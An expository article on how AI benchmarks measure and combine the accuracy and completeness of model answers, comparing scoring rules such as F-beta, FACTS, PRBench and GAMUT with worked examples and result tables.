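Even with an agreed list, somebody has to decide whether the answer contains each item. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about influential European film directors. The reference list includes Federico Fellini, but the answer calls him "Il Maestro", so a search for his name would miss him. The search would also wrongly count Jean-Luc Godard, who is on the list but whom the answer names only as an inspiration for somebody else.

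Judge models are better than word matching at finding reference facts in an answer, but not if they get everything at once. When Ardestani and colleagues put all the reference facts and all the facts from the answer into one prompt, the judge often matched a reference fact to itself or to something else on the same subject. Their method, LongRecall, takes one reference fact at a time, picks out a few likely matches, first by wording and then by meaning, and has the judge decide whether those are enough to establish the fact. They scored the matching decisions against another model's labels, which agreed closely with people's on a small sample. With the same Gemini model as judge, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.86 on questions whose answers are lists of names, but only from 0.42 to 0.53 on experts' questions with answers in ordinary paragraphs. Measurements of coverage in professional prose may therefore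 contain considerable matching error.

Other disagreements have no obvious right answer. In two cases, the human judges accepted an answer that the models rejected. One reference fact placed the town of Pittston in Luzerne County, and the answer described the location correctly but left out the county. In a question on professional ethics, the reference required communicating conflicts of values and explaining the basis for one's ideals. The answer dealt thoroughly with conflicts of values but didn't explain the basis for one's ideals.

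Most of the disagreements Ardestani and colleagues examined went this way, so a judge model will probably report lower coverage than a person would. The strict reading seems right for a checklist of drug warnings, because half a warning can be dangerous, but it seems fussy for a question about a town.

### A list that is complete by construction

In a few fields, the data contain everything a complete answer should include. Santillana used timing data from Formula 1 races, which record when each driver stopped for new tyres, which type they fitted and where they finished. The task was to explain a strategy decision using only the data supplied. One example is an "undercut", in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to get ahead while the rival is still on worn ones. A complete answer about an undercut gives the laps on which the two drivers stopped, the type of move, whether it worked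 and how much time it gained. Checking is also simpler than with free text, because a program only has to compare a stated lap or position with the recorded one.

Santillana built 7,253 such tasks from 157 races and tested six models on a sample of 207, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are the English and Portuguese results, with precision (P) and coverage (R) both measured against the race data:

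| Model | English P | English R | English F1 | Portuguese P | Portuguese R | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
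| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Portuguese, adding coverage swaps the top and bottom of the ranking. Grok 4.3 was narrowly the most precise model but came last on F1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least precise and came first. The paper presents Grok's fall as its main example, but it happened only in Portuguese. In English, Grok had the best coverage and the best F1, and the big change was DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from last on precision to third on F1.

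Precision varies little, from 0.80 to 0.90 across the three languages. Coverage ranges from 0.42 to 0.84, so the ranking depends mostly on coverage. A single model's coverage can also vary by language. Grok covered 84% of the facts in English and 46% in Portuguese, so coverage measured in one language may be a poor guide to coverage in another.

Some of the comparisons are shaky. A content filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the English questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so their English scores are based on fewer questions than the other models'. Santillana also reports that when the program extracting the claims hit a usage limit, it recorded some answers as containing no claims, which reversed a ranking until he rescored them. However, a second extraction model from a different company ranked the six models in the same order.

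To test whether the prompt's neutral wording caused the omissions, Santillana told five models in English to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Grok fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Precision held steady or rose slightly for all five, so the new instruction doesn't seem to have caused extra errors. Santillana concludes that the neutral wording was not the cause of the omissions, but he doesn't explain the strange finding that asking for more facts produced fewer. Given the trouble with the extraction program, a fault in the scoring is hard to rule out.

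A second test with public weather forecasts showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least precise of five models, at 0.86, but it covered 85% of the recorded facts. The other four were more precise, at 0.91 to 0.95, but covered only about half of the facts.

An answer counts as complete here if it covers the facts in the data that Santillana's program can recognize. One model named a driver's teammate as Verstappen and credited him with a swing in the title fight, though neither claim was in the data it received. It still got perfect precision, because the program had no category for such claims. The list for a tyre strategy has laps, tyre types and positions but no reasons, so an answer could contain every item without answering the question of why the team stopped when it did.

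A fixed list is also easy to train for. Santillana trained a Llama model with only a billion parameters on explanations that a template had generated from the data. It reached an English F1 of 0.98, well ahead of every large model in the test, but he acknowledges that it did so by reproducing the template.

### Complete for whom?

In practice, all five methods apply the same standard whoever is asking. *Relevance is not enough* (Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) bases its standard on what the reader needs. The researchers built a question-answering system about drinking water with members of the Newark Water Coalition, a community group in New Jersey. Someone who asks about the lead in their tap water can get an accurate concentration and still not know whether it is above the legal limit, how it could affect their health or what to do next. Together with the community, the researchers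 defined a complete answer as one with everything the person needs to understand what the result means for them, including what remains uncertain.

Two people rated 648 of the system's answers by this definition. Standard automatic relevance scores, which measure how well an answer and its sources fit the question, explained about 1% of the variation in the ratings. An evaluator therefore can't use relevance as a substitute for completeness. This result isn't evidence against reference lists, because relevance scores were never meant to measure completeness.

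The full version of the system sorted each question into one of four types and checked whether it had found the evidence on a general list for that type. For a question about regulations, for example, it looked for the rule, its purpose, how it works and what people must do to comply. If something was missing, it searched again, and it filled all the gaps in about 74% of the questions that had any. Checking against these lists did not improve the raters' completeness scores, which averaged 0.749 with the check and 0.751 without it on a scale from 0 to 1. Nakarmi and colleagues point out that most of their test questions were simple, and the check might help more with harder ones.

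The case for fixed lists is strongest where an outside standard exists. A company's privacy notice must include the legal basis, even if a particular customer isn't interested. Even then, the details depend on who is asking, since the item about a data protection officer applies only to companies that have one. No such standard exists for "tell me about Mary I", and a schoolchild and a historian would want different lists.

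Importance weights reduce this problem, because a disputed item at the edge of the list then has little effect on an answer's score. But in Jafari and colleagues' method, the judge model that sets the weights is given only the question. It might give a low weight to advice about using tap water in baby formula, which could be the most important sentence in the answer for a parent with a newborn. A more open list can also be incomplete. GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, sorts about 15 checks per question into three levels of importance and treats the useful facts beyond a required core as open-ended. A finite set of checks can only sample those facts, so an answer could score 100% and still leave out something useful.

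It is probably best to treat the core items on a list differently from the rest. Experts can often agree on the core for a given task, and covering it means much the same thing for every reader. Beyond the core, a coverage score measures how well an answer suits the reader the score's designers had in mind. Evaluators can at least find out who that reader is. When Nakarmi and colleagues gave a judge model only a written definition of completeness, its scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the human ratings. After they trained a model on some of those ratings, the correlation was 0.73.

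## How a single score combines accuracy and completeness

Leaderboards need one number to sort by, so most evaluators merge precision and coverage into a single score. The formula they choose can decide which answer wins. In the GDPR example, answer A covers nine of the twelve required points without error, while answer B covers all twelve but adds four false claims. Seven scoring rules treat them like this:

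| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| F2, which favours coverage | 0.789 | 0.938 |
| F0.5, which favours precision | 0.938 | 0.789 |
| Pass only if complete and free of errors | fail | fail |
| Points covered minus false claims, divided by 12 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Share of the twelve points covered | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Pass only if it covers all twelve points | fail | pass |

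The answers tie under two of the rules, A wins under two, and B wins under three.

### Weighting one side more: F-beta

Evaluators who care more about precision (P) or about coverage (R) can replace F1 with F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

The setting b controls how much coverage counts relative to precision. At b = 1 the formula is F1; higher values favour coverage and lower values favour precision. Because the formula squares b, a small gain in coverage raises F2, where b = 2, four times as much as the same gain in precision when the two are equal. The two gains are worth the same only when coverage is b times precision.

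A manager whose lawyer will check the draft might reasonably choose b = 2, since a lawyer can strike out a false claim more easily than notice a missing one. Someone who will act on the answer without checking it might choose b = 0.5. In this example, the choice of b determines which model ranks first.

F-beta breaks the tie between A and B, but it creates other ties. A third answer that covered all twelve points with twelve correct claims but added sixteen false ones would have a precision of 0.43 and an F2 of 0.789, exactly the same as A's. Someone who sees only that score can't tell a short answer with no errors from a long one that is mostly wrong.

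### Passing both tests: FACTS Multimodal

Another approach gives an answer credit only if it passes one test of accuracy and another of completeness. FACTS Multimodal, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, works this way. It has about 1,500 questions about images. For each one, people wrote a rubric of relevant facts and marked each fact as essential or non-essential. A judge model then gives every answer two verdicts:

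- Coverage: does the answer include the essential facts?
- No contradiction: is the answer free of claims that conflict with the rubric, the image or common knowledge?

The accuracy score is the share of answers that pass both.

Both verdicts apply to whole answers, so a no-contradiction rate of 65% means that 65% of answers passed, not that 65% of their claims were correct. A single contradiction fails an answer, however many claims it makes, while an invented detail passes if it conflicts with nothing. The coverage verdict is looser. An answer can probably pass with some essential facts missing, because the researchers set the pass mark at half of them when they compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

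The rule can treat very different answers alike. One model, asked to describe a mural of the alphabet, covered all four essential facts but said the artist's signature was in white text on the mural, when it was in black text below. Another response, to a question about a butterfly's genus, named the wrong one. Both answers fail, although the first would satisfy most people and the second is useless.

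The rule can also give two models the same score for different reasons. GPT-5 mini scored 41.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.0%, with error bars of 3.5 points either way. Subtracting the combined score from each of the separate pass rates shows why answers failed:

| Model | Passes both | No contradiction | Coverage | Fails on coverage only | Fails on contradiction only | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
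| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 58.8 | 67.7 | 11.9 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 57.3 | 68.4 | 11.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 23.6 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.0 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 12.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 20.6 |
| o3 | 39.9 | 55.7 | 62.2 | 15.8 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 62.1 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 26.0 |
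| Grok 4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 35.9 |

GPT-5 mini contradicts something in 35% of its answers, compared with 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it covers the essentials less often, in 59% of answers compared with 65%. The combined score doesn't show this difference. Someone writing image descriptions for blind readers, who can't check them against the picture, would have good reason to prefer GPT-5 mini.

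The paper gives no error bars for the separate verdicts. If they are about as wide as those for the combined score, the 11-point gap in contradictions is clearly real, and the 6-point gap in coverage probably is too.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes Gemini models as oriented towards recall and GPT models as oriented towards precision. That is broadly right, but knowing which company made a model is not enough to guess its profile. OpenAI's o3 has a profile much like Gemini 2.5 Flash's. o3 also nearly ties with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 has fewer contradictions and lower coverage.

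The combined score also depends on whether the two kinds of failure occur in the same answers. If a model passes each test on 60% of questions, its combined score could range from 20%, if no answer fails both tests, to 60%, if every failing answer fails both. GPT-5 mini's two pass rates add up to more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but Flash has the same combined score because more of its failures occur in the same answers.

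The judge model's ratings matched human ratings only moderately. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 for the percentage of essential facts that each answer covered. When the judge's pass and fail verdicts were compared with the human ones, the macro F1 was 72.3 out of 100 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for identifying passes and the F1 for identifying failures.

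Most of the judge's mistakes were failing answers that people passed. When it failed an answer, people agreed about 65% of the time on coverage and 63% on contradictions. The published figures imply that the judge passed about 44% of the test answers on coverage, compared with 56% for people, and about 65% on contradictions, compared with 72% for people. The low scores are therefore partly due to strict judging, and the gaps between models are reliable only if the judge is about equally strict with all of them.

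### Averaging further: the FACTS Score

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which announced the tests, ranks models by a FACTS Score, the plain average of their accuracy on Multimodal and three other tests. In Parametric, models answer single-fact questions from memory. In Search, they answer harder factual questions and can use a search tool. In Grounding, they write long answers based on a supplied document. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private.

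| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Multimodal | 41.5 | 41.0 |
| Parametric | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Search | 67.9 | 60.0 |
| FACTS Score | 45.9 | 50.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash now leads by 4.5 points, and its higher rate of contradictions on images has no effect on the result. Its biggest advantage is on Parametric, where a model scores nothing for declining to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of those questions and Flash declined 5%. When they did answer, GPT-5 mini was right half the time and Flash a third of the time. GPT-5 mini therefore gave wrong answers to about 16% of all the Parametric questions and Flash to about 64%, roughly four times as many.

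Grounding also requires an answer to pass on both accuracy and completeness, but its bar for completeness is much lower. Judge models first check that the document supports every claim that needs support. They then fail any answer that avoids the question. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. An answer that gave two of five reasons might well pass.

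The average can also hide a decline on one test. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest FACTS Score, 68.8, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.1. But on Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0, a gap larger than the error bars. Anyone choosing between them to summarize documents would have done better to ignore the overall score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* says that looking at the tests separately gives the fullest picture.

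The ranking changed as new models joined. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about AI benchmarks, reported that GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal with 46.9% among the 21 models the newsletter counted. All the large developers have released stronger models since then, so the table of separate verdicts is more useful for understanding the scoring rule than for choosing a model now.

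### Adding and subtracting rubric points: PRBench

Professional benchmarks often add up points. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks collected from 182 professionals. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. Positive weights are for things a good answer should contain, and negative weights are for things it should leave out. In a question about a bank's cash reserves, giving the correct formula for the liquidity ratio earns 10 points, and recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance earns 7. One criterion with a negative weight covers discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

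The score for one answer is

s = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A model's score is the average of s over all tasks, clipped so that a negative average becomes zero. Clipping matters only for very bad models. For example, averages of −0.1 and −0.4 would both become 0. The addition loses more information, because useful content can cancel out an error.

Suppose the positive criteria for a legal question are worth 40 points. An answer that earns 20 points with no errors scores 0.50, and so does one that earns 30 but loses 10 for an error. Under PRBench's definitions, a −10 error makes an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical", so the second answer may be unusable, while the first is half complete. Whatever the size of the penalties, some pairs of very different answers will tie.

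Akyürek and colleagues also use a second formula, which sets the worst possible score for each task to 0 and the best to 1. If the negative criteria in the example add up to −20, the two answers still tie, at 0.67. A blank answer would score 0.33 for avoiding every listed mistake. The researchers use this version to compare categories of criteria, because in some tasks a category contains only negative criteria, and the first formula doesn't work for those.

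The category scores show differences between models that the total doesn't. In legal answers, GPT-5 was more than 10% ahead of Grok 4 Fast Reasoning on following correct procedure, while Grok led by a large margin on disclosing risks and ethical limits. But these categories still don't separate accuracy from completeness. Legal Accuracy, for example, measures whether a statement of the law is "applicable, correct, and complete".

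The judge model, o4-mini, agreed with experts on whether an answer met each criterion nearly as well as the experts agreed with one another (macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.81). The problem therefore comes more from adding up the marks than from the individual marks.

Current models are on the live leaderboard that Scale Labs maintains. In early December 2026, these were some of its legal scores:

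| Model | PRBench Legal |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2 |
| Muse Spark Open | 59.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1 |

(In October 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 also led the finance half, with 59.5, on Scale Labs' home page.)

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5 scored 0.01 points apart, though GPT-5 is more than a year older. Claude Fable 5.1 scored ten points higher than 5.2, and part of that gap may be because Scale Labs ran 5.1 at a higher reasoning setting. But the score doesn't show whether 5.2 left out more of what the rubrics ask for or made more of the mistakes they penalize. That difference would matter to a law firm, because a prompt asking for more detail might fix the omissions but probably wouldn't fix the mistakes.

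A model can also score low here and still do well at other legal work. GPT-6.2 Astra is near the bottom of the table but leads the legal test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* with 41.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 26.5%. That test requires models to work out what a client needs and carry the matter through to a finished document, rather than answer a question.

### Partial credit and complete answers

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, publish two scores side by side. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. A model reads the case and answers in free text, and a judge model checks the answer against a list of equally weighted criteria drawn from the instructor's solution. If an answer meets m of k criteria, then

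Standard score = m/k

Complete Answer score = 1 if m = k, and 0 otherwise

Both are averages over all the questions:

| Model | Standard | Complete Answer | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% | 38.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% | 48.3 |
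| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% | 50.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model, drops the most from the Standard score to the Complete Answer score. Among the three models in the main comparison (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), Gemini drops the most by a wide margin. It is 6.8 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Standard score and 17.6 points behind on the Complete Answer score. The two scores rank the models in nearly the same order, and the two swaps are well within the margins of error. But the choice of score affects how far apart the models seem, and whether a reader concludes that they are close to mastering this kind of work or only halfway there.

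The drops are large because each question has about 14 criteria. If a model had an 88% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria, and the chances were independent, it would meet all of them only 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all of them 50% of the time, so its misses must cluster in certain questions. The Complete Answer score also depends partly on how finely the instructor's solution is divided into criteria. With five criteria instead of 14, the hypothetical model would meet all of them 53% of the time.

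Two subjects with similar Standard scores can also differ greatly on the stricter Complete Answer score. The three main models' Standard scores averaged 89.5% on strategy questions and 91.9% on decision analysis, but their Complete Answer scores averaged 41.5% and 82.5%. A manager who read only the Standard scores would expect to do about the same amount of fixing in both subjects.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that failing an answer over one missing criterion can be unreasonably strict when a question has no single right answer. They describe the models' output as strong drafts that still need review, which seems fair.

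For both scores, however, the judge checks only whether the answer meets each criterion accurately. As Patel and colleagues say, it does not look for false or unsupported content outside the checklist. Answer B from the GDPR example would therefore get full marks on both scores, so a "Complete Answer" can still contain errors.

A pass mark just below 100% is a compromise between the two scores. The tax test in Surge AI's DAYJOB series counts an attempt as a pass if it reaches 95% on the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of the time. Pass rates alone don't show whether the failed attempts scored 94% or 20%.

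### Overall grades and preference votes

The simplest single score comes from asking people which answer they prefer or what overall grade they would give it. The score then depends on how much each person happened to care about accuracy, completeness, or anything else.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, compared this approach with others. They had 47 business experts write 413 questions about decisions facing European executives, such as how to involve a German works council. Two experts graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranked all the models' answers by preference. A model "solved" a question if its average grade was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the requirements, so this rule also requires an answer to pass both tests.

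| Model | Solved | Ranked first | Average grade | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 22.5% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 9.4% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 7.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 5.0% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 5.7% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

The columns rank the models in the same order, except that the last two swap places on first-place votes. But the votes exaggerate the gaps between models. Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the checklist, yet experts ranked it first more than twice as often. A small but consistent advantage is enough to win most votes, so the votes show which model won but very little about the size of its lead.

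Preference rankings also depend more on who is judging than checklist rankings do. Arnal and colleagues measured how similarly two experts ranked the same answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.34 for preference rankings and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist of requirements, though neither is high.

### When one number is enough

A single score is useful to a buyer who needs to make a shortlist from thirty models. It also makes it harder for developers to promote only the metric on which they do best. On FACTS Multimodal, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best combined score, Gemini 3 Pro has the best coverage, and GPT-5 mini has the best no-contradiction rate, so Google and OpenAI could both advertise a first place unless models were ranked by one agreed formula.

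Training also requires a single score. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce answers that earn a higher reward, and the reward for each answer has to be one number. Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers are already exploring rubrics for this purpose. Rewarding only precision would encourage one-sentence biographies of Mary I, and rewarding only coverage would encourage padding and guesses, so a combined reward is better than either. But the model's behavior then depends on how the formula weighs errors against useful additions. If an error subtracts 10 points and useful additions add 10, training gives the model no reason to leave out the additions to avoid the error.

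The case for ranking models by a single score is strongest when one model is better on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.5 on coverage and on contradictions, so applying F-beta to those two rates would put it ahead whatever the value of b. In the EuroExec results, nearly every measure gives the same order, so a reader loses little by looking at just one. GPT-5 mini, however, is first of the fifteen models on avoiding contradictions and eighth on coverage, so its rank depends mostly on how the formula weights the two.

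A single score is reasonable if the relative harm of errors and omissions is known and is about the same for everyone who will use the score. A company that screens documents for one purpose can estimate the harm from a missed item and from a false alarm, then set b accordingly. A public leaderboard isn't designed for one particular use, so it has no such basis for setting b. Evaluators also need to fix the formula before they see the results, since choosing b afterwards amounts to picking a flattering metric.

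Evaluators can usually publish the separate accuracy and completeness figures next to the combined score without extra measurement, because they have to measure both to apply F-beta or a pass-both rule. Google DeepMind did this for FACTS Multimodal in its technical paper, but the table in its announcement gives only the FACTS Score and the four test scores.

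## How the penalty for errors changes a ranking: the GAMUT benchmark

Combining accuracy and completeness into one score requires deciding how much worse an error is than an omission. In GAMUT, the benchmark that Meta introduced in July 2026 in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, an answer gets 0 for each required point it leaves out and −2 for each one it gets wrong. Meta also published each model's rates of omissions and errors, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with a different penalty.

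### Questions and rubrics

GAMUT has 1,813 questions about images in ten everyday subjects, including plants, food, vehicles and local places. Most of the images are photographs taken with smart glasses, in which the object is often small, rotated or badly lit. The questions are ones the wearer might ask aloud. For example, someone looking at a car might ask for its make and model, detailed performance figures and common maintenance problems. To answer well, the model has to identify the object and then write several paragraphs about it.

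A plain checklist doesn't suit many of these questions. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is compulsory. If someone asks how an object reached its modern form, the right steps in the wrong order are a mistake. So the rubric for each question starts as a structured description of a complete answer, which Meta calls a meta-rubric. It has five kinds of item:

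- a single fact
- a strict list, in which every entry is required
- a flexible list, from which an answer needs enough entries but none in particular
- a process, whose steps have an order
- a relationship between two things

Each item is Answer-Critical (a correct answer must contain it), Valuable (it clearly improves the answer) or Context (helpful background). Fixed rules then convert the items into separate checks for a judge model. For example, an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one Answer-Critical check, that the answer names at least two of them, and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score. For longer lists, a few higher thresholds replace the individual checks so that dozens of minor options don't dominate the rubric. A process gets one check for each step and at least one more for the order.

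The average question has 15.2 checks, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical, 5.8 Valuable and 3.5 Context. With a fixed list, an answer loses points for giving different but equally good examples. Flexible lists, which appear in 86% of the rubrics, only partly solve this problem, because the examples still have to be among those the rubric's writers found.

### Four verdicts and a formula

The judge model gives each check one of four verdicts. Suppose a check requires an engine size of 269 cubic inches. Under Meta's instructions to the judge, "around 270" meets the check, "between 250 and 300" partially meets it, and "340" contradicts it. If the answer doesn't mention engine size, the point is missing. With M, P, S and C as the number of checks that get each verdict, in that order for meets, partially meets, missing and contradicts, the score for one tier of importance is

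s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer's overall score is 0.6 times its Answer-Critical score, plus 0.3 times its Valuable score and 0.1 times its Context score. Meta chose these weights so that an answer covering only the essentials would get roughly a passing mark.

An error lowers a score by more than the two-mark penalty alone. Suppose a tier has ten checks, and an answer meets eight, partially meets one and misses one. Its score is 8.5/10, or 0.85. If the answer had left out one of the eight points it met, it would score 7.5/10, or 0.75. If it had got that point wrong, it would score 5.5/11, or 0.50. The omission lowers the score by 0.10 and the error lowers it by 0.35, three and a half times as much. With the error, the answer loses the mark it would have earned for the point and two more, and the denominator rises by one.

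### What the verdicts show

These are the results for the six highest-scoring of the 14 models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The last four columns give the percentage of checks that received each verdict.

| Model | GAMUT score | Meets | Partially meets | Missing | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 | 54.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
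| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 |

All three companies behind these models have since released stronger ones.

Omissions far outnumber contradictions for every model. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro misses 29% of the checks and contradicts 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score only 1.3 points apart, but Opus 4.8 misses more of the checks (38.6% versus 30.5%) and contradicts fewer (2.6% versus 5.9%). Opus 4.8 has the lowest contradiction rate of any model.

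A model can also have a low contradiction rate because its answers leave a lot out. GPT-4o, well down the ranking with a score of 34.2, has answers that contradict only 3.4% of the checks but miss 54% of them. A fairer comparison counts only the checks that a model's answers address. On that measure, the contradiction rates are 7.4% for GPT-4o, 7.8% for GPT-5.4 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, much closer than the raw rates suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro is at 5.8%, and Opus 4.8 still has the lowest rate of the models in the table, at 4.2%, so its low rate isn't just a result of leaving things out.

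### Changing the penalty

The published percentages allow a rough test of how much the penalty matters. The table below applies the formula to each model's overall shares, with different penalties in place of the 2. It ignores the three tiers and pools all the questions, so its scores for a penalty of 2 differ from the published ones.

| Penalty | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
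|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 35.9 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 22.9 | 20.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Opus 4.8 by 2.5 points with a penalty of 1 but trails it by 2.2 with a penalty of 2. The order changes at a penalty of about 1.5, or probably a little closer to 2 with the tiers included, because Opus 4.8's published lead is only 1.3 points. At a penalty of about 4.6, Opus 4.8 also overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro and ranks first.

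The answers and the judge's verdicts did not change. Whether Opus 4.8 or Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks higher depends on a value judgement about how bad errors are compared with omissions. For models that score around half marks, an error lowers the score twice as much as an omission under a penalty of 1, and about three and a half times as much under a penalty of 2. Either penalty is reasonable, but someone identifying a mushroom to eat would probably want a higher one than someone identifying a houseplant.

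Meta says it penalizes contradictions more than omissions because a cautious answer should outrank one that is confident and wrong. That seems right for a factual benchmark, but it supports any penalty that makes an error clearly worse than an omission, and Meta doesn't explain why it chose 2 over 1.5 or 3. Some comparisons don't depend on the choice. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro meets more checks and contradicts fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it stays ahead at every penalty in the table.

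The importance weights are another value judgement. Opus 4.8 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Answer-Critical checks, 59.4 to 55.8, but lower on the Valuable ones, 43.9 to 47.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro would overtake Opus 4.8 if the Answer-Critical weight fell from 0.6 to below about 0.42 and the Valuable weight rose by the same amount. Few people would want to give the essentials less weight than the extras, though, so the weights are easier to defend than the size of the penalty.

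The result also depends on where the judge draws the line between "partially meets" and "contradicts", which the instructions leave ambiguous. Under these instructions, an answer that touches on a topic with "wrong specifics" partially meets a check and gets half a mark, while a materially wrong statement contradicts the check and loses two marks. Moving 1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's checks from the first verdict to the second would lower its pooled score by 2.7 points, about twice the published gap between it and Opus 4.8.

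### False claims outside the rubric

The penalty applies only to errors about points in the rubric, however large it is. If the twelve GDPR points from the opening example were GAMUT checks in a single tier, answer A would score 0.75 and answer B would probably score 1.00, because none of B's four false claims is about what the notice must contain. For the same reason, Opus 4.8's 2.6% contradiction rate doesn't mean that 97.4% of its claims were correct.

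Tests on medical rubrics suggest that this gap matters in practice. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model plant a single error in each, such as a wrong dose or an unsupported extra diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded the original and altered answers with the same rubrics. A tie was the most common result on all three benchmarks tested. On HealthBench, which did best, the probability that the original scored higher (counting ties as half) was 0.60, where 0.50 is chance.

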